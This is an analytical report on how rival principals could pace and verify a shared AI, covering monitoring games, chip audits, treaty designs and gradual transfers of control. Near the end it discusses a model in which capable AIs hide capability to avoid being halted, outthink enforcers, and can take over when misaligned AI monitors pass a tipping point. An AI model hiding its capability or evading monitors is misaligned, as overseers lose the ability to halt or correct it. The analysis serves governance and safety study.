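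Chadefaux gives historical examples of such restraint. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid alarming Britain into an attack. In 1951, France, West Germany and other states put their coal and steel industries under a joint High Authority. Germany's economy could then grow without Germany turning that growth into military power unnoticed. The Authority could not physically enforce its decisions, but its monitoring could give early warning. Chadefaux suspects many more cases leave no record, because states that expect a build-up to cause trouble never begin it.

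There are several reasons why a deal of this kind might be impossible or cost too much:

- Some sources of power, such as knowledge and training, are hard to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, since they work mainly in combination with material resources. AI expertise likewise needs chips, so a limit on chips restrains even a party with excellent researchers.
- Power can come in lumps. A state's first nuclear weapon is one example, and a complete copy of a powerful model might be another. B may have to choose between a concession too small to satisfy A and one so large that B becomes the party with reason to fear the future.
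- The same resource may provide both benefits and power, as chips do when they serve customers one day and train models the next. A deal can then fail if B is much less patient than A. A needs a large concession now to protect its future, and B doesn't care enough about later gains to make it.
- A concession to A also weakens B against everyone else. The more rivals B has, the more it loses.
- Leaders may face opposition at home. A would-be assassin attacked Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, in 1930, after he signed a naval agreement that many on the right considered treason. A successor may also abandon the schedule.

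The third and fourth problems seem the most serious for AI. Computing power is useful for almost everything, and two principals that limit themselves will worry about a third principal that does not. Bringing other countries into the agreement would help with that worry.

Chadefaux also assumes that both states know exactly how much power each has. A can rely on B to hold back only if A would notice if B didn't.

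### Growth and delay that a rival cannot interpret

B would gain nothing by starting a forbidden programme if A could see it and would break the bargain in response. If A cannot see it, B may be tempted to start one, and A has to act on suspicion. A could then break a bargain that B was keeping, or keep one that B had already undermined. Debs and Monteiro (2014) study investments in power that a rival cannot observe. According to Dong's *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (2023), they show that such investments can lead to a peaceful shift in power, but that uncertainty about a shift usually carries some risk of war.

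Dong studies a related uncertainty about why the other side in a negotiation is delaying. In 1903 Russia was slow to answer Japanese proposals over Manchuria, and blamed bureaucracy, illness in the royal family and the Emperor's holidays. After months of tolerating this, Japan concluded that Russia was buying time to strengthen its forces, and went to war in 1904. In 1915 China stalled talks over Japan's Twenty-One Demands while it quietly sought foreign support. Japan thought China was unlikely to grow stronger, so it kept talking, and eventually had to drop its harshest demands.

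In Dong's model, one state is either rising or static, and its rival doesn't know which. A rising state gains strength if negotiations stall. But talks sometimes stall by accident, so the rival must decide whether to wait or fight without knowing the cause. Dong uses a 45 percent chance of an accidental delay as an illustration. Suppose the rising state's payoff from a war would rise from 0.35 to 0.75 of the prize. A rival that could tell accidental delays from deliberate ones would tolerate an accidental delay as long as it thought the chance of facing a rising state was below 50 percent. If it can't tell them apart, that limit falls to about 31 percent.

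Uncertainty therefore has opposite effects at different levels of suspicion. When suspicion is below 31 percent, the rising state can stall and still finish its rise without a war. Between 31 and 50 percent, the rival fights after a delay, though it would have forgiven the delay if it had known the cause.

Repeated delays are stronger evidence of a rise than a single delay. Suppose a rising state always delays and has a 10 percent chance of completing its rise in each period. Each further delay without a visible rise then doubles the odds that the state is rising. A rival that initially puts the chance that the state is rising at 10 percent would raise its estimate to 31 percent after two delays and 64 percent after four.

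In an AI agreement, the delay might be a postponed inspection or a late report on computing use. The parties would benefit from agreeing in advance on how late a report may be, which reasons count, and what other access inspectors get in the meantime. But making accidental delays rarer would also make a real breakdown look much more like cheating. If accidental delays happened only 15 percent of the time, each delay would multiply the estimated odds of cheating by six.

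### How much monitoring is enough

Even good monitoring takes time to detect a secret programme, and detection helps only if the other side can still respond. Gan models this as a game in which two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to pause capability research. Each can keep to the pause or secretly advance. If one advances, the other can restart its own programme, provided it finds out within its response window.

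The game gives each country 1 for surviving and 4 for full control of the future, which the two share equally unless one breaks out successfully. A catastrophe destroys both values, and its chance is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and developing costs 0.8. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

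| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
| One advances and the other does not respond | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 1.0 each |

Suppose the follower can get 3.2 from a secret advance if the leader doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if the leader does and the race resumes. Keeping to the pause gives the follower 2.5. Cheating stops being the better choice once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

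Monitoring intensity, m, is the average number of findings per month while a country is cheating. Over a window of w months, the chance of at least one finding is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires m × w to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least about 0.032, and a shorter window requires proportionally more monitoring.

The gain from cooperating limits how much monitoring the parties will accept. Each party's payoff is 1.5 higher if both pause than if both race, and monitoring at intensity m lowers it by 27 × m. Neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that intensity, deterrence works only if the window is at least 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each party's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

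With the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of success. To cut that to 10 percent over a 12-month window, the parties would need an m of about 0.19, more than three times the most they would accept. A government that feared a reckless rival, which might cheat even when cheating isn't worthwhile, would find the minimum level inadequate.

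The threat to restart must also be believable. In this example, the country that discovers the cheating will restart, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. If it thought a race would almost certainly end in catastrophe, it might prefer to wait, and the other side could then cheat openly.

### Why time runs out during a pause

The follower's window is its catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner. Gan says agreements can therefore last only a limited time.

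| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The value of the agreement drops below 1.0, the value of racing, at month 18.9. From then on, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The gap between the countries' best models stays the same throughout, so anyone watching only that gap would get no warning.

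This is the kind of power shift that threatens A and B, except that the shift is in what each side could do if it broke the agreement. Measuring capability will not reveal it, so the parties also need to count chips.

Several changes move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
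| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, matching the research reduces the risk of catastrophe by about a third, because the follower's safety work would otherwise proceed at half the leader's rate. Applying the same cut to the game raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more affordable. Inspectors would have to verify the safety research too, but the parties would still benefit if this raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

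Halving the cost of monitoring has an even larger effect, allowing the agreement to hold until month 31.8 of the planned 36. By then, so little of the pause remains that the leader would resume on schedule before a secret programme could catch up.

A slow restart can waste much of this benefit. A leader that needs two months to restart shortens the agreement by eight months. The principals might therefore keep research teams and plans ready during a pause, even though this could look like preparing to cheat.

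### Why near-equal rivals have less time

In Gan's model, equals have less time for a pause than a leader and a follower that is well behind, though a pause may seem easiest between equals because neither has a lead to protect. A follower that is well behind copies much of its progress from the leader, and it runs out of ideas to copy as it closes the gap. It must then rely on its own research, which is slow if it has few chips. A follower with plenty of chips does not slow down like this.

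If copying accounts for 41 percent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 percent, and its own research makes up the difference, the initial catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6, and the agreement can last only 2.5 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would then take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so the agreement cannot start unless monitoring becomes cheaper, though halving the cost would be enough.

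Two countries with equal models need a different test, since any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. How long their agreement can last depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is six months of full-speed progress, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If it is 12 months, the agreement can last 12.4 months, and if it is 18 months, the agreement can last 22.8 months.

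Unequal prospects also make an agreement harder to sustain. Gan's two countries expect equal control after a race. If the leader instead expects 60 percent, the agreement holds for only 2.9 months, because the follower gains less by cooperating and has more to win by cheating. With the 80–20 division between A and B, the same formulas require a window of about 22 months, so the agreement could not start. If the agreement guaranteed B 30 percent of control instead of 20, the required window would fall to 12 months, and the agreement could just begin. A better deal for the weaker party can therefore replace some monitoring, although guaranteeing B much more than 30 percent would start to tempt A to cheat.

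These results complicate the case for equal access to the shared AI. Sharing each new model prevents the host from gaining a private lead, but it also narrows the capability gap between the parties and gives each less time to respond to cheating. Principals that share models therefore also need tighter controls on chips.

### What the dates depend on

The 18.9-month figure depends on assumed inputs, so it is not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The cost of monitoring, the leader's own 12-month window, and the idea that findings are always true and public are also assumptions. If the leader's window shrinks as chips accumulate, the agreement may last only 12.4 months.

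The game also counts a secret advance as a success once the follower overtakes the paused leader. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that paused for the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6. The follower gains only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower could use it to disable the leader's data centres.

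The risks assumed in the game are milder than those in the simulation, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause about 2 percent. At the simulation's risk levels, the leader would at first be too afraid of a race to restart, so its threat to do so would not be believable. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes less dangerous and the threat believable, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. Under a lower estimate of the danger, a 25 percent risk from full-speed AI development, the agreement could barely begin at the baseline monitoring cost.

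Gan models a single round of decisions. Repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, since each side would have future cooperation to lose, while false alarms would make it harder. Even with adequate monitoring, both countries might race because each expects the other to. The direction of the result is more robust than the date, since the window gets shorter in every version of the model that begins with one. If full-speed AI progress takes twice as long, the main date changes only slightly, to 19.1 months.

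### What inspectors would check

Pacing rules limit different things, but most depend on knowing how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. The auditors would check that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no other chips.

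A cap on research compute needs such reports. Lifland argues that a lag on new models does too, because auditors have to know that no internal work is using a model too soon. Requiring approval for each training run raises the same problem, since someone has to confirm that no one is doing an unapproved run.

Lifland also wants auditors to look beyond training runs. If a rule delays the runs but leaves researchers free to improve their methods, unused improvements pile up. The next approved run could then produce a sudden jump in capability, which a pacing agreement between A and B should prevent.

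Counting chips is the most basic check and the most directly relevant to Gan's clock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of tracking their location. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could begin this immediately, but they would have to admit foreign inspectors. Alternatively, hardware built into the chips could report their location, so fewer visits would be needed.

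Evaluators inside companies can test what a model can do and see whether safety research is really under way, neither of which can be learned from chip counts. The outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November are an early version of this. For A and B, evaluators would be most useful for verifying matched safety research and agreed capability levels, and chip counts for judging how fast either side could break out.

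### When transparency itself is a threat

Inspections can reveal more than whether a party is complying. A rival can use a list of data centres to choose targets, and inspectors who examine research could learn methods worth copying. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue, in Gan's summary, that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten security. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this tradeoff among the main challenges for AI agreements. It also notes that the burden of proof is lopsided when a party has to show that it is not doing something.

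Gan's game counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so it leaves this danger out. Suppose that accepting inspections makes each country lose 0.3 in security, a fifth of what it gains by cooperating. The agreement would then last about 12 months instead of 18.9. If the loss were more than about 0.64, the two countries would not sign.

The party with more secrets probably loses more from inspections. When A is ahead, A's methods are worth more to B than B's are to A, so A loses more even if both sides are inspected equally. Tools that confirm a fact without exposing the details behind it would therefore help an agreement last longer, by making monitoring cheaper and less threatening. Another approach is for the parties to keep few secrets.

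### Two designs for a US–China agreement

That second approach is part of AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the central proposal of the *AI 2040* scenario. The plan would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. In the scenario, the United States and China sign the deal in 2029.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how two governments that distrust each other could make a pacing agreement work. They would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would then trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can audit. The planners estimate that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The equipment for continuous monitoring would take another year or two to develop.

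Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same time and the same rate, until the pause in the mid-2030s. The plan also restricts rapid AI-driven economic growth to zones that all parties monitor. Without this restriction, if the United States grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. Few pacing proposals deal with shifts in power caused by unequal economic growth.

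*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is stricter. It would stop progress towards superintelligence instead of managing it. It limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Runs above 10^24 operations, a threshold some well-known models of 2025 exceeded, would be illegal. Those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.

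| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shared ceiling that rises until a pause near top human level | A ban on large training runs |
| Research | Continues in public | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification |
| Chips | Joint control of new supply, with nearly all chips in audited data centres | Monitoring of any group larger than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025 |
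| Who decides | The United States and China, with other countries in a minor role | A US–China council that can admit other states |
| Duration | About a decade | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |

The ban on research is the most contentious difference. Scher and colleagues say they dislike it but consider it necessary, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After three years, 16 chips could do what once took 432, so inspectors would have to search for much smaller groups of chips. Governments would check on research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

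Plan A accepts faster progress in exchange for a shorter agreement. *Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons not to stretch the agreement over many decades. Political tension could end it, better chips and methods would make dangerous AI easier to build in secret, and a country might use the 1.5 percent of chips that nobody had found. The planners estimate that a secret programme using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

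Gan's equations give a similar answer. If two countries are equal and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, a hidden programme with 1.5 percent of one country's chips and no way to get more would need almost 12 years to make that much progress, or a little over eight if it used every chip for research. If its stock of chips doubled every six months instead, it would need only about three years. Control over new chips could therefore make Plan A's five-year pause possible, even though Gan's main example fails in less than two years. But these figures ignore improvements in method, which would shorten the time, and a hidden programme could learn from Plan A's public research.

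A party can also break either agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and using all its chips. The other side would know immediately, but it would also need to respond in time. *Plan A* refers to "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably meaning that each side could destroy the other's computing capacity. Under the draft treaty, governments would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a forbidden programme. Scher and colleagues considered the objection that leaving chips in existence makes an open break too quick. If the world dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against dismantling them to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

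Plan A suits A and B better than the draft treaty because it lets the shared AI keep improving and tries to keep the parties level, while the treaty would leave them little new to share. The treaty deals more thoroughly with third parties, however. Its designers expect that without global enforcement, the next closest country would reach the frontier within a couple of years of a US–China halt, so they include export controls and pressure on countries that refuse to join.

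### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments are still a long way from either design. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026; Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House describes a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. China's State Council uses almost the same words but calls it an AI dialogue.

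Neither passage mentions a limit on development, a count of chips or an inspection. An incident channel could still help a later pacing agreement. If an inspection were late or a system failed, each side could explain itself before the other assumed the worst. In Dong's model, however, an explanation does little to calm a suspicious rival who cannot check it, so the channel would work best alongside some means of verification.

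Scher and colleagues would also start with measures to build confidence and transparency before moving to binding limits, and the September agreement could be a first such step. They warn against moving too slowly, because it becomes harder to locate all the chips as they spread more widely and as governments see more reason to build secret facilities.

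## Handing over authority in increments

Even if A and B can check each other's chips and models, they still have to decide how control of the shared AI will change as B grows stronger. Authority can pass from one principal to another, such as when B's weight in the AI's objective rises from 20 to 80. It can also pass from the principals to the AI, such as when people stop approving each of its decisions. Nobody has tried the first kind of handover with a shared AI, so the case for doing it in increments rests on economic theory. Handovers from people to AI have begun on a small scale in medicine.

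### Six tranches from 80:20 to 20:80

Suppose A moves ten points of weight to B each year for six years, starting a year after they sign, and each party's weight equals its share of the AI's benefit. With a discount factor of 0.95, A averages about 0.30 of the yearly benefit by staying, compared with 0.75 by leaving at the start. If B gave nothing in return, A would have to spread the transfer over about 228 years in equal annual installments to do as well by staying.

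Tranches alone therefore can't keep A in the bargain. Either custody rules and penalties must bring A's lock-in payoff below 0.30, or B must make up the difference with a payment worth about nine years of the AI's whole benefit. Tranches still limit what each side can lose if the other fails to deliver on an agreed exchange.

Suppose custody rules have lowered A's lock-in payoff far enough. In return for each tranche of ten points, B promises to place a block of its new data centres under joint custody. A moves the first ten points and releases the next ten only after B hands over the block. Ten points are worth as much to B as two years of the AI's whole benefit, because B keeps them forever. If handing over each block loses B the equivalent of 1.2 years of that benefit, B gains the equivalent of 0.8 years on every exchange.

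| Tranche | Weights afterwards (A:B) | What B saves by keeping its block | What B loses if A then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70:30 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 60:40 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 50:50 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 40:60 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 30:70 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 20:80 | 1.2 | 0 |

A risks the same amount each time, the ten points it has just moved, but its protection shrinks because it can threaten to withhold only the rest of the schedule. After the fifth tranche, B would rather keep its data centres than complete the one remaining exchange, and after the sixth, A has nothing left to withhold.

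A can foresee this, so it won't release the fifth or sixth tranche. The fourth then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules it out, and so on back to the first. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) describes the same unravelling among contributors to a joint project. Nobody contributes in a known final period, so nobody contributes in the period before it either.

### Shrinking tranches and an open end

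One way to avoid the last-step problem is to have no known last step. *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) studies a seller who invests for a buyer's benefit when no court can enforce payment. The seller won't invest everything at once, because the buyer could then take the full benefit and pay nothing. But the seller can invest in small steps, taking each one only after the buyer has paid for the previous one.

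Investing in instalments works if neither side knows which instalment will be the last, and if the instalments shrink. As the total approaches its limit, the buyer has less future investment to lose, so each new instalment has to be less tempting. In a numerical example, the relationship has a 10 percent chance of ending after each instalment, and the ideal total investment is 1. The first five instalments are about 0.20, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. The first secures 70 percent of the possible gains, and all five secure 91 percent.

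If B's duty shrinks in proportion to each tranche, the fastest schedule that B would honour under the figures assumed for A and B starts with a tranche of 22 points, and each later tranche is about 37 percent smaller than the one before. A's weight falls to about 24 after six years and approaches 20 without reaching it. This schedule leaves no margin, because B would do just as well by defaulting. If the first tranche were 15 points and each later one a quarter smaller, B would lose about 1.65 times as much by defaulting as it gained, but A's weight would still be about 31 after six years.

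The time between tranches also matters. In this example, the burden of B's duty equals 60 percent of what the tranche is worth, so B honours a schedule of this kind only if the discount factor from one tranche to the next is above 0.6. With ten years between tranches, the factor would be just below 0.6, and no choice of tranche sizes would lead B to honour the schedule.

### When to start small instead

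Under a schedule that begins with its largest tranche, A gives up more than a third of the total before it has seen B keep a single promise. That is sensible if A understands B's incentives and doubts only that they will last. If A doesn't know what kind of partner B is, there is a good argument for starting small and increasing the tranches over time.

Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models two partners who each doubt the other's motives and jointly choose how much to put at stake. Watson shows that only one equilibrium, in which they start small, survives a strict test of whether the partners would renegotiate it. Starting small helps because a party that has nothing to gain from long-term cooperation may cheat early, when the stakes are low, according to a summary on Grantome of a research project on the same idea. *Starting Small and Commitment* adds that partners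 who would cooperate can do so however pessimistic they are about each other at first, and that in the best equilibria the cooperative and uncooperative types separate quickly. Andreoni and Samuelson found support for starting small in the laboratory.

A and B could combine the two shapes by starting with a trial tranche of two or three points, then moving to the largest tranche and making each later one smaller. The trial would test the joint procedures more than B's later intentions.

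What B gives in return also affects how the size of the tranches should change over time. Pitchford and Snyder contrast their result with a model of venture capital in which the instalments eventually grow, because each one adds to the collateral that protects the investor. Data centres in joint custody could protect A in this way, unlike money that A spends as it arrives. The more securely B's contributions tie B to the bargain, the less the later tranches need to shrink.

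### Tranches that A can take back

Lockwood and Thomas explain why a handover has to be gradual when nobody can undo it. In their model, two players choose a level of cooperation in each period and can never lower it. If one player fails to cooperate, the other can't respond by cutting back and can only refuse further increases. If both moved to full cooperation at once, neither would have any increases left to withhold, so each would do better by cooperating less.

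In most versions of the model, cooperation never becomes complete. In one example with a discount factor of 0.8, each player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. The best joint level is 1, but the players start at 0.4 and climb towards 0.8. Close to full cooperation, another small step by both players brings almost no joint gain, but a player who skips its own step still avoids the full loss from taking it. A and B might do well to leave the last few points off the schedule, since they would be the hardest to secure and probably the least valuable.

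A little reversibility helps. It lets a player who cheats withdraw more, but it also lets the other side punish more severely, and Lockwood and Thomas find that the second effect is larger when reversibility is small. In their model, though, the players are identical and neither is gaining strength outside the game.

B's strength outside the bargain limits what the threat of reversal can achieve. Suppose that after the sixth tranche A could restore the original 80:20 weights if B kept its block. That would cut B's weight from 0.80 to 0.20, but if B could lock in 0.75 by breaking the bargain, it would do that instead and lose only 0.05 a year. That loss is worth about 0.95 years of the AI's benefit today, less than the 1.2 that B saves by defaulting, so B would still default. If joint custody had reduced what B could lock in to 0.50, B would stand to lose about 5.7 years' worth and would deliver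 the last block.

The kind of authority in the tranche therefore matters as much as its size. A joint body that still controls the system can reverse changes to weights and votes, but nobody can take back a copy of the model or methods that B's engineers have learned. A should hand these over only when it could accept B having them permanently. The reversal clause also needs a narrow trigger, so that A can't use a minor lapse as a pretext for recovering its old position.

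### Concessions too small to resist

Moving slowly is also dangerous because small concessions can add up to a large one even though none of them is worth a fight. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this as "salami tactics". A would lose 0.05 of the yearly benefit by breaking the bargain, so if B demands four extra points outside the schedule, A does better to give in. If each concession also weakens A's outside position by four points, A faces the same choice again at 76 and at 72. Fifteen such demands would take A from 80 to 20.

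If A foresaw the whole series of demands, it would resist the first, but B can always promise that each demand is the last. A published schedule partly solves this problem, because any demand outside it is a breach, however small. A and B can also agree on points where the handover pauses until both consent to continue, and on a minimum weight for A.

A stopping point is only useful if A's refusal to go further is believable. Compte and Jehiel (1995), in *On the Role of Arbitration in Negotiations*, show how the option of calling an arbitrator can make it believable. In their model, two parties take turns making concessions to divide something worth 1. Either may instead call an arbitrator, who leaves past concessions in place and splits the remainder equally, but each side then loses c. In equilibrium, parties that negotiate an agreement generally concede just enough to leave the other side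 indifferent between conceding further and calling the arbitrator. They can then credibly refuse to concede more until the other side does.

The arbitrator also makes the concessions gradual, because none can exceed 4c, where c is what arbitration costs each side. If one side concedes an amount C, arbitration becomes worth C/2 more to the other. Leaving discounting aside, the two sides could then insist on a total of 1 + C/2 − 2c. They have only 1 to divide, so C can't be more than 4c. If arbitration costs each side 5 percent of the total, the largest possible concession is 20 percent.

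A and B both have reason to want arbitration that takes few points from whoever calls it. If A lost one point instead of five by having a breach reversed, A could gain by resisting much smaller demands. In Compte and Jehiel's model, however, reducing the loss from arbitration also leads to smaller concessions and longer delays, and if the loss is small enough, the parties call the arbitrator immediately. This happens because the arbitrator in the model divides whatever is left. A and B could avoid much of the problem with an arbitrator who may enforce the agreed schedule but not rewrite it.

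A floor also has to be enforceable. If B alone controls the machines by the time A's weight reaches 20, B can ignore a clause that guarantees A 20 points. A would need to keep a veto over changes to the weights, or part of the key needed to run the model.

### Weights that follow correct predictions

The tranches so far follow a timetable, but Critch and Russell show that weights may also have to shift because the principals disagree about what will happen. They study Pareto-optimal policies, where no alternative would make one principal better off without making another worse off. Such a policy multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the AI has since observed. If the principals hold the same beliefs, these factors are equal and the relative weights stay fixed.

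The shift can be large and sudden. Suppose A and B start with weights of 80:20, and the AI observes something that A thought 10 percent likely and B 90 percent likely. The new weights are in the ratio 0.8 × 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.9, or about 31:69. In the cake example, this makes the robot give the whole cake to B instead of A. A second such observation would move the weights to about 5:95.

For the split between A and B to move from 80:20 to 20:80, B's predictions must have given the full series of actual outcomes 16 times the probability that A's did. Two strong disagreements are more than enough if B is right both times. If B gives each outcome 60 percent and A gives it 40, B has to be right about seven times in a row.

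Both principals can welcome this rule at the start, since each expects its own predictions to come true. But Critch and Russell note that the contract helps only if the principals are still willing to uphold it after its implicit bets are settled. They defer to later work the case in which principals keep some active control over the system. A principal that has just lost most of its weight but remains strong outside the bargain has an obvious reason to leave.

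A and B could reduce this risk by betting less. If the robot used the rule for half of the cakes and split the rest evenly, each principal would expect 23.5 per cake on average instead of 27, but the loser would receive 10 per cake instead of nothing. They could also let predictions affect how the AI distributes benefits while leaving votes and custody on the timetable, so that a principal who forecast wrongly would keep its means of protection.

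Using the AI to enforce the bargain between the principals itself transfers authority to the AI. If the AI ran the whole schedule and released each tranche when B had done its part, the schedule would bind B only if B could not overrule the AI, and then A could not correct it either.

### Letting an AI prescribe

Utah has begun to transfer authority to AI in this second sense. In a pilot that began in early 2026, an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are eligible. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000.

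Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describe a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Dinsmore also reports a random check of about 10 percent after that. Counting by class is the more cautious method, because a good record with blood pressure drugs is weak evidence about antidepressants.

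The number of cases limits what the reviews can reveal. If doctors find no serious error among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 1,250 patients without an error, that upper limit falls to about 0.24 percent. An error that affects one patient in a thousand has about a 22 percent chance of appearing among the first 250, and about a 71 percent chance among the first 1,250. The later random check is therefore important, and it means that checking never stops entirely.

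Utah's medical board still thought the Doctronic pilot had moved too fast and urged its immediate suspension. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The pilot's stages depend on the number of cases, so the AI doesn't gain authority just because time passes. The department calls the pilot a controlled test that grants temporary relief from the rules.

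A and B could copy several of these features, including separate counts for different kinds of decision and permanent sampling by reviewers from both sides. But Utah's problem is easier because the state can end the pilot, and renewing prescriptions does not make the AI harder to stop. Most errors would also harm one patient at a time, whereas a shared AI that managed its own training or security might do all its damage in one failure.

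### When the AI is the party growing stronger

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) considers what happens if people can no longer take authority back. "Mutualism" here means a relationship that leaves both humans and AI better off than each would be without the other. The model treats humans and AI as parties dividing a stock of resources. It assumes only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, not that they have inner experience.

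An AI that doesn't care about people will give them resources only in return for what they contribute. If it could produce a fraction θ of its full output without them, it will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources to keep their help. People will be better off than before AI only if their share exceeds a minimum, which in Mohseni's formula is a fifth if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. Exchange can then work only while θ is below 0.8, and the limit is lower if sustaining human labour and institutions takes more than a fifth of the resources.

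This condition doesn't include the AI's capability. An extremely capable AI that still needed people for a quarter of its output could have a reason to keep giving them a share, although a strong bargaining position might let it give them too little. An AI that needed nobody would leave people their fifth only if it cared about them, or if they could destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce.

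In a two-period version, people are in A's position and the AI is in B's. After the first period, people can halt the AI's development and keep the current terms. They do so whenever they expect worse terms later, even if some later division would have left both sides better off. A binding promise about the later share would prevent these needless halts. But the promise has to hold against a party that may eventually outthink whoever enforces it, so Mohseni advises people to build ways to enforce such promises while they can still halt the AI. For A and B, that means settling before the first tranche how the AI's authority can be limited.

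A rule that stops the handover when the AI reaches a certain capability could fail by giving the AI a reason to hide that capability. Under the model's conditions, every highly capable AI hides its capability if it would otherwise be halted, whether or not its aims match those of its makers. Mohseni recommends also tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power.

Handing the monitoring to other AIs carries a similar risk. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 20 percent of the resources. Suppose also that when all the AI monitors are aligned, they catch half of the misaligned systems and confiscate everything those systems hold. Misaligned systems then die out if they make up less than 60 percent of the population, and take over if they make up more. If the monitors catch only a quarter, the tipping point falls to 20 percent. At least some reviewers of a shared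 AI should therefore not be AIs of the same kind.

Mohseni assumes, rather than shows, that more capable AI will be more independent of people and harder for them to hurt. But new tasks for people might keep appearing, and an AI with limited wants might leave people alone. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party in the model is whoever controls it, so the problem is again one between principals.

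Suppliers lose leverage over an AI that can get what it needs from any of several identical suppliers, because they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. If A and B each supplied the shared AI with chips and power separately, the AI could replace either with the other. They would keep more control by supplying the chips and power jointly, even after most of the weight had passed to B.

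## How arms-control treaties phase their obligations

Suppose two rival states each have 10,000 nuclear warheads and agree to cut to 6,000 each. If one state cuts first, it is weaker until the other follows, and the other may then decide not to cut. A phased schedule divides the cuts into instalments with set dates, so each side risks only one instalment at a time.

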